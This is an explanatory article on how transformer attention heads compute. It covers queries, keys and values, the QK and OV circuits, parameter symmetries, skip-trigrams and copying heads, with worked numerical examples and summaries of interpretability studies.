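# How attention heads select values, and how their query, key and value projections are learned

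## What does an attention head compute?

An attention head is a small component of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. At each position in a text, the head compares that position with itself and the ones before it, divides a fixed total of attention among them, and passes on a mixture of their information in those proportions. In a standard transformer, heads are the only parts that move information between positions. The larger model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 36 layers of 64 heads each, or 2,304 in all. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Most later language models keep only its decoder, the half that generates text.

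### From text to a prediction

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (201,088 entries in the gpt-oss models). An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer then adds its output to the stream, whose current value at position i is written x_i. The name "residual stream" comes from interpretability research, the study of what trained networks compute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it.

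Each layer has an attention part, which contains the heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position independently. In the original design, the MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative values to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Newer models replace the middle step with more elaborate functions.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final x_i into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Many papers also call the scores inside an attention head "logits", but those are a different quantity.

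A model trains by predicting each next token in a very large body of text. The cross-entropy loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each number in the model's matrices, then shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A head's matrices start out random, and everything the head comes to do results from these small shifts. Their exact form for queries, keys and values follows from the computation below.

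### One head, step by step

A head has three input matrices, and it applies them to the residual stream at every position:

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_j = W_K x_j,  v_j = W_V x_j

The results are the query, the key and the value. The query is usually described as the information sought at position i, the key as what identifies position j to other positions, and the value as the information position j supplies if the head selects it. This description helps readers remember the roles, but all three are just short vectors, and the arithmetic works whether or not any of them has a meaning a person could name.

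The head then scores each pair of positions with a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k

Here d_k is the number of entries in a query or key. The attention score s_ij is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by √d_k keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with d_k. Suppose the entries of q and k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Their dot product then has variance d_k, so with 128 entries and no division, a typical score would have a size of around 11, and the exponential of 11 is about 60,000. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push the softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small, which would slow learning.

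The head then applies the causal mask, replacing s_ij with minus infinity for every position j later than i. The exponential turns these scores into exactly zero. Training needs the mask because the model makes predictions at all positions of a text in parallel, and position i could otherwise copy the answer from position i+1.

A softmax over the remaining scores gives the attention weights:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im), with the sum over positions m ≤ i

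The weights for one query are all positive and sum to 1. They depend only on the differences between scores. A position whose score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight.

Finally the head averages the values with these weights and projects the result back to the full width of the residual stream:

g_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

x_i ← x_i + W_O g_i

Here g_i is the mixed value and W_O is the output matrix. W_Q and W_K affect the output only through the attention weights, while W_V and W_O determine what an attended position contributes, so we can study the two pairs separately as the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

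These formulas leave out a few things that real models contain. They don't include position, so the score s_ij doesn't depend on how far apart i and j are. The original transformer added a position-dependent vector to each embedding. Many recent models rotate the queries and keys by angles that grow with position, which makes the score depend on the distance between i and j. The formulas also omit normalisation. The gpt-oss models, for example, rescale the residual stream by its root mean square before passing it to each attention layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that layer normalisation, which is older and slightly more complicated, can be folded into the neighbouring matrices except for multiplication by a single number per position. Most analyses of heads, including theirs, therefore leave it out.

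### The heads of a layer add up

Vaswani and colleagues describe a layer with several heads in a different way. They join the mixed values of all the heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. That sounds as though the heads blend together at the end. Elhage and colleagues cut the large matrix into blocks of columns, one per head, and the blending disappears:

[W_O^1, W_O^2, …] · (g^1, g^2, … stacked) = W_O^1 g^1 + W_O^2 g^2 + …

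Each head multiplies its own mixed value by its own output block, and the layer adds the results to the residual stream. Implementations often join the mixed values and multiply them by one large output matrix instead, because a single big multiplication runs faster on the hardware. The sum is more useful for understanding the layer because it shows that no head's output depends on another's within that layer. Removing a head removes one term from the sum, though later layers will respond to the changed total. During training, however, all heads share one loss, so what one head already does well affects what the others learn.

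Many current models give up some of this independence to save memory. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the text. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the remedies. The simplest is grouped-query attention, in which several heads keep their own queries but share one set of keys and values. The formulas for scores, weights and mixed values stay the same, with k_j and v_j shared by the heads in a group. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), all but the two smallest of Google's Gemma 4 models also reuse keys as values in the layers that attend across the whole text, so those layers do not have three separate projections.

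### A worked example with three tokens

For example, a head with d_k = 2 might have the query (2, 0) at the third position of a text. It divides the query's dot product with each key by √2, or about 1.414.

| Position | Key | Value | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.673 | (0.673, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.164 | (0, 0.164) |
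| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.164 | (0, 0) |

The mixed value is (0.673, 0.164). Position 1 is the only one whose key matches the query, and it gets about two thirds of the attention. Position 2's key is at right angles to the query, but its value still contributes to the result because a softmax over finite scores never gives a weight of exactly zero. Position 3 gets the same weight as position 2 but contributes nothing because its value is zero. A position's influence on the output therefore depends on the size of its value as well as its attention weight.

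Lengthening the query without changing its direction concentrates the weights on position 1. A query of (4, 0) gives weights of 0.894, 0.053 and 0.053, and a query of (10, 0) gives position 1 a weight of 0.998. "Selection" is therefore always a weighted average, and it comes close to a single choice only when one score is much higher than the rest.

How far above depends on the number of competitors. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) contains a short proof. If one of N positions has weight 1−ε or more, the others share at most ε, so the weakest of them gets at most ε/(N−1). The ratio of two weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores. The gap between the highest and lowest score must then be at least

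log((N−1)(1−ε)/ε)

If all the other scores are equal, a position's score must be 5.3 higher than the rest to get 99% of the weight among three positions, 11.5 higher among a thousand and 12.9 higher among four thousand. The gap in the first version of the example was 1.4.

Real heads often fall short of this. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's earlier Gemma models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in every head. The average gap was 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion one. With a gap of 5.69, no position among 4,000 can get more than about 7% of the attention, even if all the others tie for the lowest score. The widest gaps were much larger, at 14.78 and 32.74, enough to allow nearly all the attention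 to go to one position. The researchers also trained a small model with one head to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. It did so cleanly at those sizes, but its attention became closer to uniform as they kept doubling the set size. They prove that this must happen to any softmax with bounded scores once there are enough positions.

Even when a head spreads its weight over many positions, the prediction might depend on only a few of them. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, tested this on existing models without retraining them. At every head and every query, they kept only the highest weights and set the rest to zero, then found the smallest number of positions they could keep without raising the loss by more than 5%. In 1,024-token windows of web text, Mistral-7B needed 14 positions, Llama-3-8B needed 16 and Qwen-2.5-7B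 needed 33. Gemma-7B needed 226, over a fifth of the window, although its successor Gemma-2-9B needed only 12.

These numbers may overstate how many positions a typical head needs. The same cap applied to every head in the model, so a few heads that need many positions could set the figure for all of them, and the researchers found that sensitivity varies a lot between heads and layers. Deleting positions also shrinks the mixed value, because the remaining weights no longer sum to 1. Scaling them back up substantially reduced the required number in some cases. For most of the models tested, selecting a small set of positions is a fair description of the head behavior that prediction relies on. Some heads select a single token, but only some of the time.

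### Subspaces and rank

A head works with far fewer numbers than the residual stream contains. Suppose the stream had only three entries, (a, b, c), and W_K returned (a, b). Two positions that differed only in c would then have identical keys. The directions that affect the key form a subspace, a limited set of directions within the larger space. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it uses, so W_K has rank 2 in this example.

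In a full-size head, too, W_Q, W_K and W_V each have one row per dimension of the head, so each responds to at most that many independent directions of the stream and maps everything at right angles to them to zero. W_O has one column per dimension of the head, so the head can write only into an equally small subspace. These subspaces need not line up with individual entries of the stream, because a direction is usually a mixture of many entries.

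A head typically has 64 or 128 dimensions and reads from a stream of several thousand. The table below compares the original transformer and gpt-oss-120b with three other models. The sizes for Llama 3.1 8B come from *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025), those for Meta's Muse Glimmer from *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), and those for Gemma 4 31B from *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026).

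| Model | Stream width | Heads per layer | Sets of keys and values per layer | Head dimension | Head as share of stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 512 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 8 | 128 | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 64 | 8 | 64 | 2.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 6,656 | 32 | 2 | 128 | 1.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5,376 | 32 | 16 or 4 | 256 or 512 | 4.8% or 9.5% |

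Gemma 4 is the outlier, with unusually large heads, the largest of them in the layers that attend across the whole text.

Products of these matrices also have low rank. In Llama 3.1 8B, the product W_O W_V, which maps what a head reads at one position to what it writes at another, is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Its rank is at most 128 because W_V first reduces the input to a value vector of 128 numbers.

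Small subspaces also let heads write without interfering with each other. Elhage and colleagues note that two heads can easily write to separate subspaces, and that what a head writes stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it. But the 64 heads in one layer of gpt-oss-120b have 4,096 output dimensions in total, while the stream has only 2,880, so if all the heads use their full rank, some of their subspaces must overlap.

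## How is choosing where to look separate from choosing what to pass on?

A head has four matrices, but only two products of those matrices affect what it computes. The first product appears when we substitute the definitions of the query and the key into the attention score:

s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d_k = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j / √d_k

The superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. W_Q and W_K occur only side by side, so the single matrix W_QK = W_Q^T W_K determines every score. The same substitution on the output side gives what the head adds to the residual stream at position i:

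W_O g_i = W_O Σ_j α_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j α_ij W_OV x_j,  with W_OV = W_O W_V

W_O can move inside the sum because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. Elhage and colleagues call W_QK the QK circuit and W_OV the OV circuit. W_QK takes two stream vectors and returns one number, which helps determine where the head attends. W_OV takes the vector at an attended position and returns the vector the head would write if that position got all the attention.

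Suppose the stream at each position has three entries, (a, b, c), and the head has a single dimension. W_Q returns a, W_K returns b, W_V returns c, and W_O writes its input into the first entry. The score between query position i and key position j is then a_i b_j. Changing c at an earlier position changes the value the head passes on from that position, but not the attention weight on it. In a trained head, W_K and W_V may read overlapping subspaces, in which case one change to the stream can alter both the weight and the value.

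The products are useful for analysis but inefficient for running a model. For a head of the size used in Llama 3.1 8B, W_QK has 16.8 million entries, while W_Q and W_K together have about a million. Like W_OV, W_QK has low rank. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that training an unrestricted matrix in its place would therefore produce a different class of model.

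### Freezing the attention weights

Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two circuits separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model on a text, recording every attention weight, and then running it again with the weights fixed at those values, regardless of the queries and keys. Each head's output at position i is still Σ_j α_ij W_OV x_j, but every α_ij is now a constant, so the output is linear in the inputs. Adding a vector δ to x_j changes the output at position i by exactly α_ij W_OV δ. If the model has only attention layers and we leave out normalisation, its logits become a linear function of the tokens.

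When the attention weights are not frozen, a change to x_j has a second effect because it also changes the key. In the earlier example with three tokens, the query (2, 0) gave position 1 a weight of 0.673, and the mixed value was (0.673, 0.164). Doubling the stream vector at position 1 doubles both its key and its value. If the weights are frozen, the mixed value becomes (1.346, 0.164). If they are recomputed, position 1's weight rises to 0.894 and the mixed value becomes (1.789, 0.053). The second entry falls even though the stream vector at position 2 is unchanged.

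Researchers also freeze attention weights in large models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a network of features, which are directions in activation space that represent interpretable properties. They then froze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors. For any one prompt, this makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so they could draw a graph of which features contributed to an answer.

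The graph shows what moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered B. Its graph linked features around the earlier "B" to the output "B" but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. They write that in many cases this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless".

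The missing part is the QK circuit, and it has a structure that we can also take apart. If x_i is a sum of features f_a and x_j is a sum of features h_b, the score is a sum over pairs:

s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_a^T W_QK h_b / √d_k

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this to the same question in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They obtained the features from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. A fairly small group of heads carried the "B" information, and their attention scores came largely from key-side features that mark a correct answer. Weakening those features on option B and adding them to another option's tokens changed the model's choice.

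This breakdown explains a position's attention score but doesn't fully explain its attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues still have to look through those positions by hand to find what held their scores down. The number of feature pairs is also a problem, since a hundred active features on each side give 10,000 terms.

Freezing attention also hides how heads respond to each other. On a prompt where the model had to repeat the name "Sally", Kamath and colleagues changed the prediction by intervening on the keys of roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a head in a later layer starts attending to it.

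A component's large contribution under frozen weights is therefore weak evidence that the model needs it. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) built a graph that assigns credit to components while holding attention weights at their recorded values and treating MLPs similarly. They tested it on GPT-2 small with sentences in which one of two names occurs twice and the model should supply the other. On control prompts with no repeated name, the heads that earlier experiments had tied to the task appeared much less often in the graph. Components in the first layer got high credit on both sets of prompts, and Chen and colleagues compare them to a constant that the model adds to everything. Only the comparison with the controls showed that their high credit was not specific to the task.

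### Which parts of a head are arbitrary

Since only the products matter, different matrices can give exactly the same head. Take any invertible d_k by d_k matrix M, replace W_K with M W_K, and replace W_Q with M^(-T) W_Q, where M^(-T) is the inverse of M with rows and columns swapped. Then

(M^(-T) W_Q)^T (M W_K) = W_Q^T M^(-1) M W_K = W_Q^T W_K

and no score changes. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the version for models that add constant vectors to queries and keys, which must transform in the same way.

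A single entry of a key means nothing by itself, and neither does the length of a query or its angle to a key. In the example with three tokens, suppose M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The query (2, 0) becomes (2, −2), the key (1, 0) stays the same, and the key (0, 1) becomes (1, 1). The dot products are still 2 and 0, but the first key used to point the same way as the query, and now the angle between them is 45 degrees.

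The values have a matching freedom. For any invertible N, replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N^(-1) leaves W_OV unchanged.

The subspace that W_K reads from the stream is still well defined, because the rows of M W_K are mixtures of the rows of W_K and span the same subspace. M W_K x is zero exactly when W_K x is zero, so M cannot make the keys depend on anything that didn't affect them before. The same is true of the subspaces that W_Q and W_V read and the one that W_O writes to.

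Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The subspaces a head reads therefore have meaning only in relation to other things in the stream, such as token embeddings or the output of earlier heads.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that two attention layers without rotary position encoding compute the same function only if their heads have the same M and N, in any order. The theorem requires that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads in a layer have the same W_QK. These conditions fail only for a negligible set of parameters.

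Experiments on small image and text classifiers with six layers of four heads show that training lands on different coordinates. The first attention layer was reset and retrained from different random starts. Moving in a straight line from one version's parameters to another's raised the loss along the way. Matching up the heads of the two versions still left about 62–91% of that rise. Also aligning the coordinates inside each head left 7–12%, so most of the apparent difference between the versions came from arbitrary coordinates.

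Equivalent factorisations can still behave differently during training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) observes that multiplying W_Q by a constant and dividing W_K by it preserves the scores but makes one gradient larger and the other smaller.

### Rotary positions and shared keys

Rotary position encoding, the scheme that rotates queries and keys according to position, removes most of the freedom in M. It rotates the entries in pairs, each pair at its own speed. The score becomes

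s_ij = x_i^T W_Q^T R_(j−i) W_K x_j / √d_k

where R_(j−i) is the net rotation for the distance between the two positions. It sits between W_Q^T and W_K, so M^(-1) and M no longer meet and cancel. They cancel only if M^(-1) R M = R for every rotation R that the encoding uses. Tran and colleagues prove that M must then treat each pair separately, and may only rotate it and rescale it. That leaves two free numbers per pair. A head with 128 dimensions has 128 free numbers in M instead of 16,384.

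In a model with rotary encoding, each pair of entries responds to distance differently, so it matters which pair carries a piece of information. The orientation within a pair is still arbitrary. A head in such a model also has a different W_QK for every distance, and W_Q^T W_K alone describes only how a position's query scores against its own key. All these matrices use the same two subspaces but match their directions differently.

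Rotary position encoding does not rotate values, so N can still be chosen as freely as before. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to compress models. Storing numbers at low precision works badly when a few entries are very large, and a suitable rotation of the value space spreads their size across more entries without changing the head's output. The method does not change queries and keys because their remaining freedom is too small to help.

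Grouped-query attention ties heads together in another way, by making the heads in a group share W_K and W_V. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, introduced it as a compromise between separate keys and values for every head and one set for all of them. Each head has its own W_Q and W_O, so heads in a group can attend to different positions and write different things, but they compare their queries with the same keys and read the same value from any given position. Any M must also be the same for the whole group. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025), which aligns one model's heads with another's, therefore fits a single rotation to all the queries and the key in a group.

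Converting a model so that its heads share key and value matrices takes surprisingly little extra training. Ainslie and colleagues converted Google's T5 XXL model by averaging the key and value matrices within each group of heads, then trained it for another 5% of its original number of steps.

| Version of T5 XXL | Seconds per sample | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values | 1.51 | 47.2 |
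| Eight groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| One set for all heads | 0.24 | 46.6 |

In a test on the smaller T5 Large, averaging the matrices worked better than keeping only one head's matrices. This is odd because the coordinates of different heads need not correspond. The further training may repair much of the mismatch, although the version with eight groups already performed reasonably before that training.

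### Skip-trigrams in one-layer models

In a model with one attention layer and no MLP, we can follow both circuits all the way to actual tokens. Write t_j for the token at position j, as a list with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, and W_E for the embedding matrix. Leaving out normalisation, the logits at position i are

W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j α^h_ij W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j

with h running over the heads. The first term depends only on the current token. It captures pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

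Each head's effect can be described by two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The first, W_E^T W_QK W_E, holds the attention score between any two tokens, up to the constant factor √d_k. The second, W_U W_OV W_E, holds the change in every output logit when the head attends fully to a given token. Elhage and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

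Reading the tables together gives skip-trigrams, each made up of a source token earlier in the text, the current token (the destination) and an output token. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is "K", the head makes "nes" more likely to come next, as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. Another example uses the name Ralph, which is a single token with a leading space (" Ralph") but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely. Most heads in these models mainly copy the tokens they attend to.

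The tables leave out position, so token scores alone do not describe heads that mostly attend at fixed distances, such as to the current or previous token. Elhage and colleagues found a few of these heads in their one-layer models.

### Why "keep … in mind" also produces "keep … in bay"

The split between the circuits limits what one head can express. The QK circuit compares the source token with the destination token, and the OV circuit maps the source token to the output token, so no part of the head takes all three as input.

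Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A head that helps with both phrases must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at". When it does, its OV circuit must raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". Suppose full attention to "keep" adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay", and no other token affects either logit through this head.

| Current token | Attention weight on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
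|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| at | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The head also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Different attention weights would scale each row up or down, but "mind" would keep its 4 to 3 advantage over "bay" in both rows. The head also can't lower "bay" after "in", because attention weights are never negative.

Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the tables of their one-layer models. They did not measure how much the errors add to the loss, but they think a head that helps with both phrases is probably worth having anyway.

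The rest of the model can compensate. The direct path from the current token can raise "mind" after every "in", but it does so whether or not "keep" came earlier. A second head solves the problem, because one head can attend to "keep" from "in" and raise "mind" while the other attends to it from "at" and raises "bay". *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* notes that this solution no longer works when more skip-trigrams share a source than there are heads, and the model may then spread them over several heads in a less readable way. In a full transformer, an MLP at the destination can also help, because it reads the current token and the head's output together.

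One-layer models can do more than a list of skip-trigrams suggests. Suppose a text contains "red" or "blue", then "up" or "down", then an equals sign, and the next token should be "yes" for "red up" and "blue down" and "no" for the other two combinations. Adding a fixed contribution from each word cannot produce this. The total contribution favoring "yes" over "no" would have to be positive for both "yes" texts and negative for both "no" texts, but each pair of texts contains the same four words, so the two pairs must have the same combined total.

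Two heads can do it. The first gives "blue" a very high score and a value of zero, so it adds nothing when "blue" is present. Otherwise, it makes "yes" more likely when it attends to "up" and "no" more likely when it attends to "down". The second head gives "red" the high score and zero value instead, and it pairs "up" with "no" and "down" with "yes". Both heads rely on the softmax, in which a high score for one token takes attention away from the others. To predict what a skip-trigram will do in a given text, we therefore also need to know which other tokens compete with its source token for attention.

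## Why is the next token so often one that a head attended to?

Trained models do a great deal of copying, largely because text repeats itself. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) suggests that most English words become more likely to appear in a text once they have already appeared in it. A head can exploit this by raising the logit of whatever token it attends to. The many copying heads in the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues also attend only to tokens that could plausibly follow the current one, so the tokens they boost are already good candidates. The architecture does not require this copying, since every token in the vocabulary gets a logit and an OV circuit can turn attention to any token into support for any other.

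### From attention weight to logit

Each token t has its own row in the unembedding matrix W_U, which we can write as w_t and call the token's unembedding direction. The logit of t is the dot product of w_t with the final residual stream. A head adds W_O g_i to the stream at position i, so its direct contribution to the logit of t, leaving out normalisation, is

w_t · W_O g_i = Σ_j α_ij (w_t · W_OV x_j)

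Each position contributes its attention weight times a number that depends on the OV circuit. In an ideal copying head, that number is a constant c if position j holds token t and zero if it holds anything else. The sum then becomes

c × (total attention weight on all occurrences of t)

A token can therefore receive the highest score even if it isn't at the position with the most attention. The table shows an ideal copying head with c = 10, applied to a text that mentions Mary once and John twice.

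| Token | Attention weights | Total | Added to its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| John | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| All other words | | 0.10 | at most 1.0 each |

If nothing else separates the two names, the model gives John about 2.7 times the probability of Mary. A token that occurs n times with equal attention scores gets the same total weight as a token that occurs once with a score log n higher. For two occurrences, that difference is 0.69. Mary's score is only 0.47 higher than John's at either mention, so John gets more total weight.

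To copy a token, a head generally has to map the token's embedding to a different direction, the one that raises the token's own logit. This is because the embedding also reaches the unembedding along the direct path, where it has to help predict the next token, as "Barack" helps predict "Obama". Elhage and colleagues therefore warn against thinking of W_U as the inverse of the embedding matrix.

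A model therefore draws its output from the tokens it attends to when heads with copying OV circuits supply most of the winning logit and the residual stream at the positions they attend to mainly represents the tokens there. In trained models, the OV circuit sometimes writes something else, earlier layers sometimes put other information at the attended position, and other parts of the model sometimes outweigh the copying heads. In those cases, the output doesn't come from the attended tokens.

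### The eigenvalue test

The matrix M = W_U W_OV W_E is a table of how attention to each token changes each logit. It has billions of entries, so Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues to detect copying heads instead of reading through the entries. An eigenvector of M is a vector v that M only rescales, so Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. Here v is a weighted combination of tokens, perhaps with positive weights on plural words and negative weights on singular ones. If λ is positive, attending to plural words makes plural words more likely and singular words less likely.

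Copying requires positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many that are complex numbers. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, and inspecting the tables led to the same conclusion. The test also takes little compute, because M has the same nonzero eigenvalues as W_V W_E W_U W_O, which has only one row and one column per dimension of the head.

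Positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies every token. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough for a counterexample:

| Attended token | Change in logit of A | Change in logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −1 |
| B | +5 | −1 |

The eigenvalues of this table are 2.62 and 0.38, both positive, yet attending to B lowers B's own logit. Elhage and colleagues say that such a matrix copies only "on average". They also considered using the diagonal of M, which holds each token's effect on its own logit, and counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. The diagonal entries and the eigenvalues have the same sum (3 in this example), so the measures usually agree, but none of them fully defines copying.

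Copying is also hard to define because heads can copy properties as well as tokens. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

### Name movers in GPT-2 small

A copying OV circuit shows what a head would do if it attended to a token, but not whether this decides real predictions. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using the two-name task described earlier on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. If a sentence mentions Mary once and John twice, and John is giving something away, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Across 100,000 examples, the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's.

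To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output at the last position with its output on a matching sentence that contained three unrelated names. They applied the replacement only along direct routes to the logits, so it did not affect any later head. The resulting change in the gap between the two names' logits measured the head's direct effect. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero) narrowed the gap considerably. They call these heads name movers. Replacing 10.7 or 11.10 widened the gap, so those two heads reduce the model's preference for the correct name.

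On average, 59% of the name movers' attention went to the correct name. The more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in its unembedding direction, with a correlation above 0.81. For the repeated name, this attention is the sum over both mentions, as the formula requires. A separate test of copying passed the stream at each name through a head's OV circuit and the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

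This is strong evidence that these heads copy names, but the model does not depend on them alone. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three at once, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. The model could not do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer disabled, but it still performed well with any single one of them disabled. The task was also designed so that the answer always appears in the prompt, which favours copying.

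Other models show a similar pattern on copying tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) looked for components shared by circuits for different inputs. It reports that in Pythia-1.4B, these components included all 25 heads that attended from the prediction position to the answer token.

### When the repeated name wins

In trained GPT-2 small, other heads reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. Early in training, however, models make the mistake in the worked example. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models, an open family with many saved checkpoints, on the same naming task throughout training. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name only 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Models of that size from nine other training runs also fell below chance.

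Dahiya and Blondin picked out 21 heads, of the model's 144, that seemed to cause the error. They then replaced only the values that these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, using values from a prompt with the other name there. The heads' output moved toward the substituted name, so they were copying the name's identity rather than favouring one answer for an unrelated reason.

At this stage, both mentions of the repeated name lowered the correct name's logit relative to the repeated name's. Replacing the middle layers' residual stream with random numbers raised that relative logit by 2.15 at the first mention and by 0.92 at the second. Copying by summed attention would produce this pattern, but the experiment does not rule out other routes from those positions to the output.

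### Copying more than the attended token

After several layers, the residual stream at a position holds more than its original token. A head can then copy something useful from that position even if the token there would be the wrong prediction.

When a word spans several tokens, a head that helps copy it may attend to a token other than the next one. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of copying in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-2-7B, for example, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". Just before the model repeats this word, heads that copy single tokens attend to "window", the token that comes next. Heads that copy whole words or names, which the paper calls concept induction heads, attend to "ane", where the model has gathered information about the complete word. The next token is "window" in either case,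 so a concept head's attention pattern shows which word is coming but not which token.

Token heads and concept heads were identified by transferring a head's output from a prompt with a repetition into one without. Token heads raised the probability of the next token in a random sequence. Concept heads raised the probability of a word's second token before the model had produced the first, which suggests that they carry the whole word. Few heads scored among the highest for both kinds.

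Disabling the heads gave more evidence that the two routes are separate. Without its top token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words and copy English ones. With 32 token heads disabled, it tended to paraphrase sentences it should have repeated, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines". Disabling its top concept heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but not at verbatim copying. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

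The information that concept heads carry isn't specific to any one language. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the same distinction between token-level and concept-level copying to pronouns, where token-level copying means repeating the most recent pronoun. Removing a small set of concept-level heads caused large drops in accuracy.

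The attended text can also differ completely from the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) describes a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki", because the question asks about a person whom the passage connects with the tower. The paper scores heads by comparing how much the relevant passage and the rest of the text contribute to the correct answer's logit. Each attended position j contributes α_ij (w_t · W_O v_j).

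On questions whose answers share no wording with the relevant passage, this score found heads that tests for literal copying missed. Gema and colleagues disabled 50 heads in Qwen3-8B by replacing their queries with average ones, then measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Heads disabled | Match with correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
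| 50 that scored highest on literal copying | 0.292 |
| 50 that attended most to the relevant passage, compared with the rest of the text | 0.148 |
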